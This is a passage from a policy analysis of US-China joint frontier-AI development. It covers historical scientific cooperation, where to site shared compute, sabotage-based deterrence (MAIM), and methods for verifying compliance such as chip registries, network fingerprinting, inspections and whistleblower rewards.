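CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had worked with Soviet scientists since the 1960s and continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states decided not to renew its agreement with Russia, which ended on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost access to CERN. CERN kept its separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where Chinese physicists had trained in the 1950s.

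Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended its cooperation with CERN but not its cooperation on the International Space Station. CERN could replace the Russian contribution at some cost, whereas the station's other partners would have struggled to keep it in orbit without Russia. This fits the view that projects survive when neither side can manage without the other. However, the European Space Agency also dropped Russia from its ExoMars mission in 2022, although Russia was supplying both the rocket and the landing platform, and accepted a delay until at least 2028. Delaying a rover was much easier to accept than abandoning a station with people on board, and European governments were under more pressure than NASA to break with Russia.

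The United States has mostly kept China out of joint space projects. When a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed in 1996, engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate. The American government concluded that their advice could also make Chinese missiles more reliable, and the companies later paid to settle the accusations. Since 2011, a law called the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission.

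China finished its own space station in 2022. It had been planning one since 1992, before the American ban that supporters of cooperation sometimes blame for the station. The ban kept some technology from China, but it also denied the United States any influence it might have gained through a shared station. Russia's behaviour suggests that this influence would probably have been small.

### What made cooperation last

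| Case | Military value of what the partners shared | Ease of copying | Dependence on the partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kama and Lipetsk | High | Easy, through training | Low once Germany could rearm openly | Closed in 1933 |
| Soviet nuclear aid | Very high | Slow, through training and construction | High for China, but falling | Ended in 1960 |
| Apollo-Soyuz | Low | Easy | High during the flight, then none | One flight |
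| Space Station | Low to moderate | Hard | High on both sides | Survived 2014 and 2022 |
| Uranium purchase | Reduced Russia's stock of bomb material | Nothing to copy | Moderate on both sides | Completed in 2013 |
| ABACC | Low | Little to copy | Each needs the other's consent to inspect | Still working |
| IIASA | Low | Already public | Low | Survived the loss of US government funding |
| CERN and Russia | Low | Mostly public | Low for CERN | Ended in 2024 |

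Neither of the arrangements that spread military knowledge lasted ten years, while the Space Station, ABACC and IIASA have each lasted more than 25 years. But low military value did not guarantee survival, since Apollo-Soyuz flew only once and CERN ended its work with Russia. Dependence seems to help arrangements last, but the Space Station is the only case in which both sides depended heavily on each other and faced a severe crisis. Eight cases are too few to separate these influences, especially because governments tend to share dangerous technology only with countries they trust or badly need.

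Joint work mostly followed a political thaw. The agreements that created Apollo-Soyuz and IIASA were signed in the same year as the first big Soviet-American arms agreements, and the follow-up to Apollo-Soyuz was dropped when relations worsened. The end of the Cold War made both the Space Station and the uranium purchase possible. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, also came after relations had begun to improve.

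Nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil is the best evidence that cooperation can build trust. It began before either country became a democracy, and the two countries allowed visits to secret plants before inspections made such access routine. But they had already settled their main dispute and neither was preparing to fight the other, whereas the United States and China have not settled their dispute over Taiwan. Joint projects may do more to maintain improved relations than to start improving them, because they give officials a reason to stay in contact when relations worsen.

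### The closest case to frontier AI

Soviet nuclear aid to China is the closest of these cases to a joint AI laboratory. The Soviet Union gave China knowledge with both civilian and military uses, and specialists carried much of it in their heads. China needed less help each year. When the Soviet Union lost confidence and stopped helping, it could not take back the knowledge it had already shared.

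But the two countries were allies when the aid began. Khrushchev wanted something from Mao and had no plans to fight him, so he was probably more generous than an American president would be to China now. Almost all the aid also went from the Soviet Union to China, whereas Chinese AI companies already build strong models and could contribute much to a joint project. The Soviet limits would also be hard to copy. A Soviet instructor in Beijing could refuse to discuss anything newer than the 1951 bomb, but researchers in a joint laboratory would be building the newest model together.

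Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how much a lead is worth. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after an attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops helping. The bomb made China hard to attack but did not let it dominate the Soviet Union. A partner that left a joint AI project with the best model might hope to dominate its rival as well as protect itself.

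A partner that left a joint AI project could also move faster than China did in the 1960s. Chinese engineers had to finish the enrichment plant at Lanzhou without Soviet help, and it produced its first bomb-grade uranium only in January 1964. A partner that left with model weights would already have a finished model. A project that shared models but kept most of the chips under American control would repeat less of the Soviet mistake, as long as China could not make enough chips itself or buy them elsewhere.

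## What happens to shared compute in a crisis

Shared chips stay where they are when a project breaks up, unlike the knowledge that the Soviet Union gave China. Their location may therefore matter as much as the agreement to share them.

### Four places to put the chips

Partners could put shared chips in one partner's territory, in matching centres in each country, or in a neutral third country. They could also keep their chips at home and make them run only with both governments' permission.

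A government that controls the territory around a data centre can cut its electricity or network cables within minutes, and its police could probably take over the building within hours. Anyone with access to the unencrypted model weights can copy them about as quickly. At 10 gigabits per second, a two-terabyte file takes just under half an hour.

| Site | Who could seize the chips | Who could cut power or network access | Who could copy the weights |
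|---|---|---|---|
| One partner's territory | The host, in hours | The host, in minutes | The host, once past any locks; the other partner only if its staff have access |
| A matching centre in each country | Each partner, in hours, but only the chips it hosts | Each partner, in minutes, at its own site | Each partner, at its own site |
| Neutral third country | The third country, in hours; a partner only by force or by putting pressure on the host | The third country, in minutes | Staff with access, or the host once past any locks |
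| National centres under joint control | Each state already holds its own chips, but has to break the locks to use them freely | The home state, in minutes; the partner, as soon as it refuses permission | The home state, once past any locks |

Withholding spare parts and software updates works more slowly, perhaps over months, because the chips keep running until they start to fail. The United States could do most of this at any of the four sites, since American companies design most of the best chips and write much of the software for them. China also has some leverage. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that many critical parts of large electrical transformers come from China, and that North American buyers already wait an average of more than two years for a transformer.

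If the partners share a single data centre, the one hosting it has nearly all the power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even a close ally may have laws that let it make a company disclose data or change how it runs a site. If the United States came to rely on foreign data centres, the host countries could also use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. A rival would have more reason than an ally to use these powers.

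Chinese companies already seem wary of using compute on American territory. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they rent remotely in Southeast Asia. Carnegie says Chinese companies probably prefer this to renting in the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

Putting a centre in each country would not make the exchange equal for both, because they have such different amounts of compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025 and China 14%. If each put a fifth of its compute in the other country, the American chips in China would make up 15% of the world total, more than all of China's own compute. If each then seized what it held, China's share would rise to about 26% and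 the American share would fall to about 63%. If the United States instead sent only as much compute as China did, China would be risking a fifth of its compute and the United States less than 4%.

A third country would have less reason than either partner to seize the chips, though one partner might threaten or pay it to do so. It would also not be very neutral if the chips were American, because the US government can attach licence conditions to foreign data centres that use them, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. The US has since reportedly stopped such data centres from renting high-end chips to Chinese companies. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, says Chinese and American companies are looking for space in the same Southeast Asian markets, and warns that vulnerabilities are easier to exploit when tenants share infrastructure. Two governments sharing a data centre would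 each have to guard against the other's engineers as well as the host's police.

If each state keeps its own chips at home under joint control, neither government has anything of the other's to seize. Each can only refuse permission for the other's chips to run. A state that bypassed the locks on its chips would regain full use of them and lose nothing abroad, so this arrangement limits the gains from cheating but does little to punish it.

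### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, AWS confirmed that the attacks caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that its fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Iran's military has also publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the region, including a data centre OpenAI is developing in the Emirates.

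These attacks are fairly good evidence that putting a data centre in a third country does not keep it out of a war. They are weaker evidence about a centre owned jointly by the United States and China, because either country would destroy its own chips by bombing it. Other attackers would not have that reason to hold back. Iran, for instance, might still have attacked a centre in Bahrain if China had owned half of it, though it would have risked angering one of its main trading partners.

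Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a data centre's physical safety. Many ordinary commercial insurance policies also exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf became 19 times as expensive after the fighting began, reaching $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that price, insuring $10 billion worth of shared chips would cost $500 million.

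### A hostage that shrinks

A shared data centre loses value as a hostage every year, even if nobody attacks or seizes it, because its hardware ages. Companies replace their chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If $10 billion worth of chips lost value evenly over five years, they would be worth $4 billion after three. But the host would also have less reason to steal them as they aged.

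Meanwhile, both countries keep buying new chips. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, or about 93% a year. That forecast is for a world with a deal in place, and individual countries will grow at different rates, so the table below also shows an assumed rate of 40% for a country that has trouble getting chips.

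If the shared cluster starts as 20% of a country's compute and nobody enlarges it, losing it in a crisis would set the country back by the time it took to add as much compute as the cluster provides.

| Years since the start | Share if compute grows 93% a year | Setback from losing it | Share if compute grows 40% a year | Setback from losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 months | 20% | 8 months |
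| 1 | 10.4% | 2 months | 14.3% | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 5.4% | 1 month | 10.2% | 3.8 months |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2 weeks | 7.3% | 2.7 months |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4 days | 3.7% | 6 weeks |

At the faster rate, a state that defected after three years would lose about two weeks' progress in building up its compute. A project could therefore become unstable without any change in what either government wanted, because the penalty for leaving had become so small. The penalty would also shrink at different speeds for the two partners. If American compute grew at 93% and Chinese compute at 40%, China would still lose a fair amount by leaving after three years, while the United States would lose very little.

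The partners could keep the cluster at 20% by enlarging it, but at the faster rate they would have to nearly double it every year. After three years, it would contain more compute than the whole country had at the start. Each government would have to keep sending more chips to a place where it might lose them, even in years when relations were bad. One advantage of regular deliveries is that a government could withhold one as a warning without seizing anything.

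The table may understate how much a small cluster matters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would be enough to do real harm if its hosts could credibly take it offline. A cluster could also matter more than its share suggests if it had the newest chips or was the only one large enough to train the next model.

### Losing the chips and losing access

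A state that loses its chips for good mostly loses money and time. Losing access for a few weeks would be much less expensive, but it could do more harm if it happened during a war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a country whose armed forces depend on foreign compute might lose access when it needs it most. They also note that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities. A government can store oil before a blockade, but not the answers its analysts will need from a model next month.

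It could not replace the site in time either. By the same estimates, a large data centre typically takes about 24 months to go from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the Emirates and 42 in Germany.

A state that loses access to shared compute can often choose which work to give up. If it lost a fifth of its compute during a naval confrontation, it could move its military work to its own data centres and make advertisers and film studios wait. The loss would then fall on its least urgent work, unless the shared site held a model or data that existed nowhere else. A cautious government would avoid that problem by never running its missile defences on chips that its rival could watch or turn off. The threat of a cutoff is therefore likely to be weakest against governments that have prepared for a conflict.

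Future access matters less in a short crisis. The prospect of losing access to a model due in six months will do little to restrain a government that expects war within two weeks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that requires no sharing. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the sabotage would come before the project succeeded rather than in retaliation for an attack.

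Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect states to begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and to treat physical attacks as a last resort. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say these threats should focus on especially risky work, such as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They want governments to discuss their limits in advance, accept inspections and avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. They argue that states will want to sabotage such projects anyway, and that MAIM would make this less chaotic.

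In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the prediction into three steps. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he estimates a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is very sensitive to his guesses, since 80% at each step would give 51% and 50% would give about 13%.

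Seeing the danger in time may be the hardest part. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, argues that AI improves gradually and that even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do. A state could keep taking steps too small to justify an attack. The paper also finds the argument for inspections circular, because states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that rivals will be less able to observe each other's progress than MAIM requires.

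Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that deterrence does not need exact limits. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. This is a reasonable answer about vague limits, but a state still has to notice that something has happened, and a blackout is much easier to notice than a change in how a laboratory does its research.

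Another objection is that sabotage may be too weak a penalty. MIRI points out that developers can resume from an earlier copy of a damaged model. A state that hoped to dominate the world, or feared that its rival would, might accept the delay. Its rivals would then have to threaten wider attacks, with a much higher risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the leading projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable.

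Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that carrying on would require heavy spending on protection, which would slow the state's research, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They may be right about the slowdown, but a government that feared its rival might well pay for the protection.

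### How long destruction would delay a rival

A 2026 model of attacks on American and Chinese compute roughly estimates how long they would delay each country's development of superintelligence. It starts with the amount of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) that a country needs for superintelligence. It projects the growth of each country's chips and the improvement of its software, removes some of the chips, and calculates how much later the country reaches the target. It assumes that the country keeps trying and can afford to keep building as planned.

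Extensive attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If the attacks come in the final year of development, the delay is at most three years. New chips and better software make up for much of the loss, and a government can recover more by giving 90% of the surviving chips to its leading project. After some of the smaller attacks, that project ends up with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

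The model probably understates the delay in some ways, because it covers only the loss of compute. It leaves out injured or frightened researchers, and investors who might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy could bomb. The results also depend on uncertain forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. Still, they make it hard to believe that confiscating a shared cluster would stop a determined state. If a country can recover within a few years from losing most of its chips, it can recover much sooner from losing a fifth of them.

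### Adding shared compute to the threat

A joint project could help with the problem that Rehman and colleagues raise. A state that also has a secret project can keep its place in the joint one by giving up the secret one, but it may lose both if it carries on. Stopping is then better for the state than being sabotaged, at least while its share in the joint project is worth having. Its partner could also start with a milder penalty, suspending the state's computing time before considering a cyberattack.

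*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Engineers in a shared data centre would see what happened there, but the project most worth sabotaging would probably be elsewhere.

The two approaches also conflict over security. A joint laboratory needs strong protection to keep criminals and other states from stealing its models, but supporters of MAIM want projects to remain open to disruption. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should avoid the strongest cybersecurity. A state would also hesitate to sabotage a building that contained its own chips and staff. If one partner used the site for something dangerous, the other might have to choose between tolerating it and destroying its own property, although it could withdraw its people first. A partner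 that had learned the joint project's methods could also rebuild faster after an attack.

Joint development seems more likely to add milder penalties to the threat of sabotage than to remove the need for that threat. In principle, two countries that shared the leading model would have nothing to sabotage, but each would probably keep its cyberweapons ready in case it found the other running a secret project.

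Two other proposals rely more on helping states withstand a shock. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to start a conflict over it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

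A country with plenty of spare compute at home is less likely to panic when its partner cuts it off, but it also has less to lose by cheating. The partners could aim for a shared centre that would be painful to lose but not essential. They would have to keep adjusting its size, because at the growth rates in the table, a loss that would be painful in the centre's first year could be barely noticeable by its fourth.

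## Verifying a joint project

A government can punish a partner's cheating only after noticing it. In a joint AI project, each government would need to check that the other had contributed what it promised, was using the shared compute as agreed, and had no covert parallel project. The first two involve people and buildings that both governments know about. A covert project is much harder to rule out, because a government would have to show that no such project existed anywhere under its control.

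In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could verify a pooled AI project today, since members of a shared institution can normally see enough to tell whether anyone is misusing its resources. They do not think states can yet verify rules about what each other's data centres compute, though a few years of serious work might make this possible. Like Bostrom, they think a single project for the riskiest AI also needs a ban on rival projects, so being able to verify the shared project meets only part of what a joint laboratory would need. David Sacks's claim that nobody could verify China's commitments on AI is fairly accurate about secret work today, but too strong for work inside a shared building.

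Money and chips are the easiest contributions to check. Accountants can confirm a payment. Engineers can count and test the chips on delivery, but they can't rule out a backdoor, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Know-how is harder to check. China could show that it had sent 200 researchers and all their notes, but it couldn't prove that it had kept nothing back. American officials might become suspicious only later, if a Chinese company's models used methods that none of the 200 had mentioned.

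### Counting and finding chips

Most proposals start with chips because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods under nuclear export rules each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes registering every advanced chip under a unique number, recording each change of owner, and auditing owners at random.

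Inspectors would compare the number of chips factories had shipped with the number they could find. Suppose a country had 5 million chips and inspectors located 98.5% of them, the share the AI Futures Project considers possible. The missing 75,000 would be enough for a frontier training run. This count would also miss chips from a secret factory, although Harack and colleagues observe that a country that puts more money and engineers into known factories has less of both left for hidden ones.

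The governments would have to decide which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware-based checks, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful graphics cards are nearly as capable as the specialised chips. Counting those cards would make it harder to evade the registry, but it would also bring in a great many video game players.

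A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as novel and not invasive, and video inspections of data centres as relatively established but more invasive. It suggests that governments first use such checks to enforce export controls, which would test them before an AI agreement relied on them.

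Physical inspection is another option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as possible now, though it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and constant monitoring for deception, and they are not yet feasible. The usual model for AI inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one. AI inspectors would have no equivalent to one of the best, wiping surfaces for traces of uranium, because a training run leaves no residue.

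### Checking what the chips are doing

Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, and its electricity use shows how hard its chips are working, but neither reveals what the chips are computing. Software can look for patterns in power and memory use that distinguish training from inference. Telling the two apart would help much less in a joint project, where both might be legal and the partners would need to know whose model was running and for what purpose.

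Partners could instead record all data entering or leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing equipment at the centre's link to the outside world to compute a short fingerprint of the traffic. If inspectors later asked to see the data, they could compare it with the fingerprint, so the operator could not substitute a different file. Harack and colleagues think the two governments could make such equipment from older, simpler chips that both could inspect, perhaps after only several months of focused work. They are less sure how long it would take to install everywhere, or what it would cost.

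Some AI chips can already produce evidence about their own work. Confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's H100, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data, so that both see the result but neither sees the other's data. Designers could add new features, such as a licence that a chip needs to run at full speed, but the new chips would take several years to replace the old ones. China would also have to trust circuits that an American company had designed.

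A simpler check is to send coded challenges to chips chosen at random. If a chip doesn't reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield notes that the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. If a partner had secretly diverted 1% of the shared chips, challenging 300 chips at random from the shared pool would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip.

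Harack and colleagues combine several of these tools to check a training run without revealing the model:

1. The developer's data centre produces fingerprints of the code, the training data and the weights.
2. The developer later loads the files into a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected and neither controls alone.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints.
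4. They then run tests that both sides have agreed, which might include repeating short stretches of the training to see whether the same weights result.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

This could work well for training inside a joint project, since both partners would want the neutral centre to succeed. It provides no information about chips that produce no fingerprints. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes six layers of checks so that one can catch what another misses, but he says they need significant research progress before states could rely on them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would prove a fact about a model without revealing anything else, currently need far too much computing to use on large models.

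Human inspectors could do some of this work sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and partners could similarly post auditors in each other's laboratories. AI systems could also read the laboratories' code and report only suspected violations. They would have to be able to recognise forbidden work, and a developer might find ways to fool them.

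### Looking for a covert project

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research and concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. It relies mainly on whistleblowers and spies to find them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

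Inspectors could also interview researchers and demand to see suspicious buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its inspectors interview staff, and it allows member countries to request short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, which that country cannot refuse. No country has ever requested one. Governments may be similarly reluctant to accuse a partner in a joint AI project without strong evidence, especially if a false accusation could end the project.

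The small number of top researchers makes a large covert project easier to notice. Scher estimates that the relevant group numbers in the thousands or tens of thousands, so an intelligence agency might notice if several hundred of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because its leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

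AI may soon remove this clue by doing the research itself. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of exposure within a year is 63%. If AI systems replaced all but 50 of them, it would drop to about 10%.

Early research also needs very few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a covert project would eventually need far more chips to overtake a joint laboratory.

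| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips a country should have | Feasible for new chips; harder for existing ones |
| Timed replies | Roughly where a known chip is | New |
| Site inspection | The chips and security at a known site | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Satellite images and power use | The size and activity of a large site | Usable now |
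| Network fingerprints | Whether an operator later produces the true data | Perhaps months to build; longer to install widely |
| New chip features | What a chip runs, or whether it has permission | Several years |
| Tests in a neutral data centre | Whether a declared training run followed the rules | A few years of serious work |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Signs of a covert project | Usable now, with uncertain results |

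### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would combine many of these methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The halt would be an alternative to joint development, but inspectors would face much the same task.

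The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is slightly below what it took to train several models that already existed in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement also bans keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025), outside a monitored site.

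An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. At 40% efficiency, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of that size is not very dangerous by itself. The 75,000 missing chips in the earlier example could reach the upper threshold in about nine hours, if their owner could link them together. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total, so they want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

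The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would be 27 times lower, and 16 H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about 67 days instead of five years. A single discovery can have a larger effect, as the transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have cut the requirement by a factor of seven. Governments would enforce the restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that remained legal.

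Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if adopted when they wrote it, but they admit serious weaknesses. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. A member state might run a secret project, and one that openly broke the agreement could move quickly because the chips would still exist. A new kind of AI that needed far less compute would make the agreement ineffective. The agreement would also give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets through inspection and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

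They do leave room for a joint project later, since one possible condition for ending the halt is a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. This reverses the order Goldstein and Salib prefer. The two countries would first stop and learn to inspect each other, and would build advanced AI together only once they knew how to control it.

### Research that rivals could share

Governments could start by developing inspection tools together. Bucknall and colleagues favour research on verification and shared protocols over shared infrastructure and joint evaluation. They judge each of the four areas by whether the work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

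Verification research mostly develops ways to confirm claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a training run used, and does little to improve the systems themselves. But the researchers may need to know a lot about each other's chips, and one side might build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

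Protocols include common definitions of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights. They reveal little because they mostly record what the partners already know. Governments may, however, try to write them to favour their own companies.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because partners could use the same chips and software for almost anything, and either might tamper with them. But a partner would find it harder to gain a large advantage unnoticed on a system both could observe. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an international research cluster could also serve as a trial for verification methods.

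To evaluate the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers look for ways to get better answers from it, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. For instance, telling earlier models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks. Tests for false or biased answers would reveal less than tests of a model's ability to hack computers.

Bucknall and colleagues do not compare the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the least dangerous areas in this ranking may not be the most useful. They give an encouraging example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Equipment for monitoring a data centre's network might also be simple enough to share, but the design of a leading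 AI chip is not.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union tested inspection tools together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. Soviet officials preferred to measure tests with seismometers. American officials doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet tests accurately, and some accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The Americans preferred their own method, CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

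Each country let the other measure one of its tests. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, for one on 14 September. The two governments agreed on detailed inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. A measuring cable so close to a bomb could have picked up signals that revealed the bomb's design, so the rules allowed for equipment to block those signals.

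Two governments could run a similar trial in one small data centre. They could take turns running a forbidden job while the other side's inspectors tried to detect it. They would learn which tools worked, and each could confirm that the other's equipment collected only what it was supposed to. But the scientists in 1988 measured explosions that both governments had announced, at known sites. Success in a shared data centre would likewise be poor evidence that inspectors could find a hidden one.

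### Secrets and targets

Inspection can make a country less secure. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his security services worked and so help foreign powers attack him. A rival could use a complete list of a country's AI chips to choose which buildings to bomb or hack. Inspectors who entered those buildings might also learn how the owner protected them.

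Declaring the largest commercial data centres reveals little, since satellites can already see them. Military sites are much more sensitive. Inspectors in a joint laboratory would see work that the partners had already agreed to share. But to rule out a covert project, each government would also have to account for the chips its armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Joint development would therefore do little to reduce the most sensitive part of the inspection.

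Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme in which one side learns that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. The neutral data centre comes close to this ideal. Harack and colleagues also suggest putting military chips in monitored containers that an army could move to undisclosed places.

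If the automatic tests were inconclusive, a human assessor could examine the files. The assessor's memory couldn't be erased afterwards as software's can, so in an extreme case they might have to live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations.

These methods protect secrets only at sites that a government has declared. Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would have to visit places that might be secret for other reasons. If China refused to let them into a military bunker, American officials could not easily tell whether the bunker held an AI project or something else.

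### Joint development compared with a verified limit

Inspectors who could reliably rule out secret AI projects could also enforce a limit on training, or a pause, without a joint laboratory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends building this capacity, which it calls an "off switch", before anyone decides to use it. A joint laboratory would need much of the same capacity, so the governments could build it before deciding whether to share a laboratory or to limit or pause training.

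A limit would be easier to check than a joint project in some respects. Under the MIRI draft, a very large new training run or an unexplained jump in a model's abilities would be a sign of cheating, but both would be normal in a joint project. An inspector who found an unfamiliar method in a company's code would have to work out whether it came from the joint laboratory or a secret one.

A joint laboratory might be able to tolerate more hidden chips than a halt could. Under a halt, a country with 75,000 hidden chips could soon move well beyond everyone else. If a joint laboratory were using 3 million chips, the same hidden cluster would have only a fortieth of its compute and would struggle to overtake it. Most of this advantage would disappear if the covert project started with the laboratory's weights and methods. The advantage also depends on the laboratory continuing to advance, which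 supporters of a halt want to prevent.

Supporters of joint development can reply that a state has less reason to cheat if it already shares the benefits. Harack and colleagues note that pooling resources can make states less threatening to each other and makes claims about their remaining resources easier to verify. In the earlier model of defection, a state stays in an agreement when pqS ≥ G, so p must be at least G/(qS). Suppose a limit is worth 60 to a state (S), cheating would gain it 50 (G), and the agreement has a 95% chance of surviving (q). Inspectors would need an 88% chance of catching the state if it cheated (p). If a joint project raised the value of staying to 100 and cut the gain from cheating to 40, they would need only a 42% chance.

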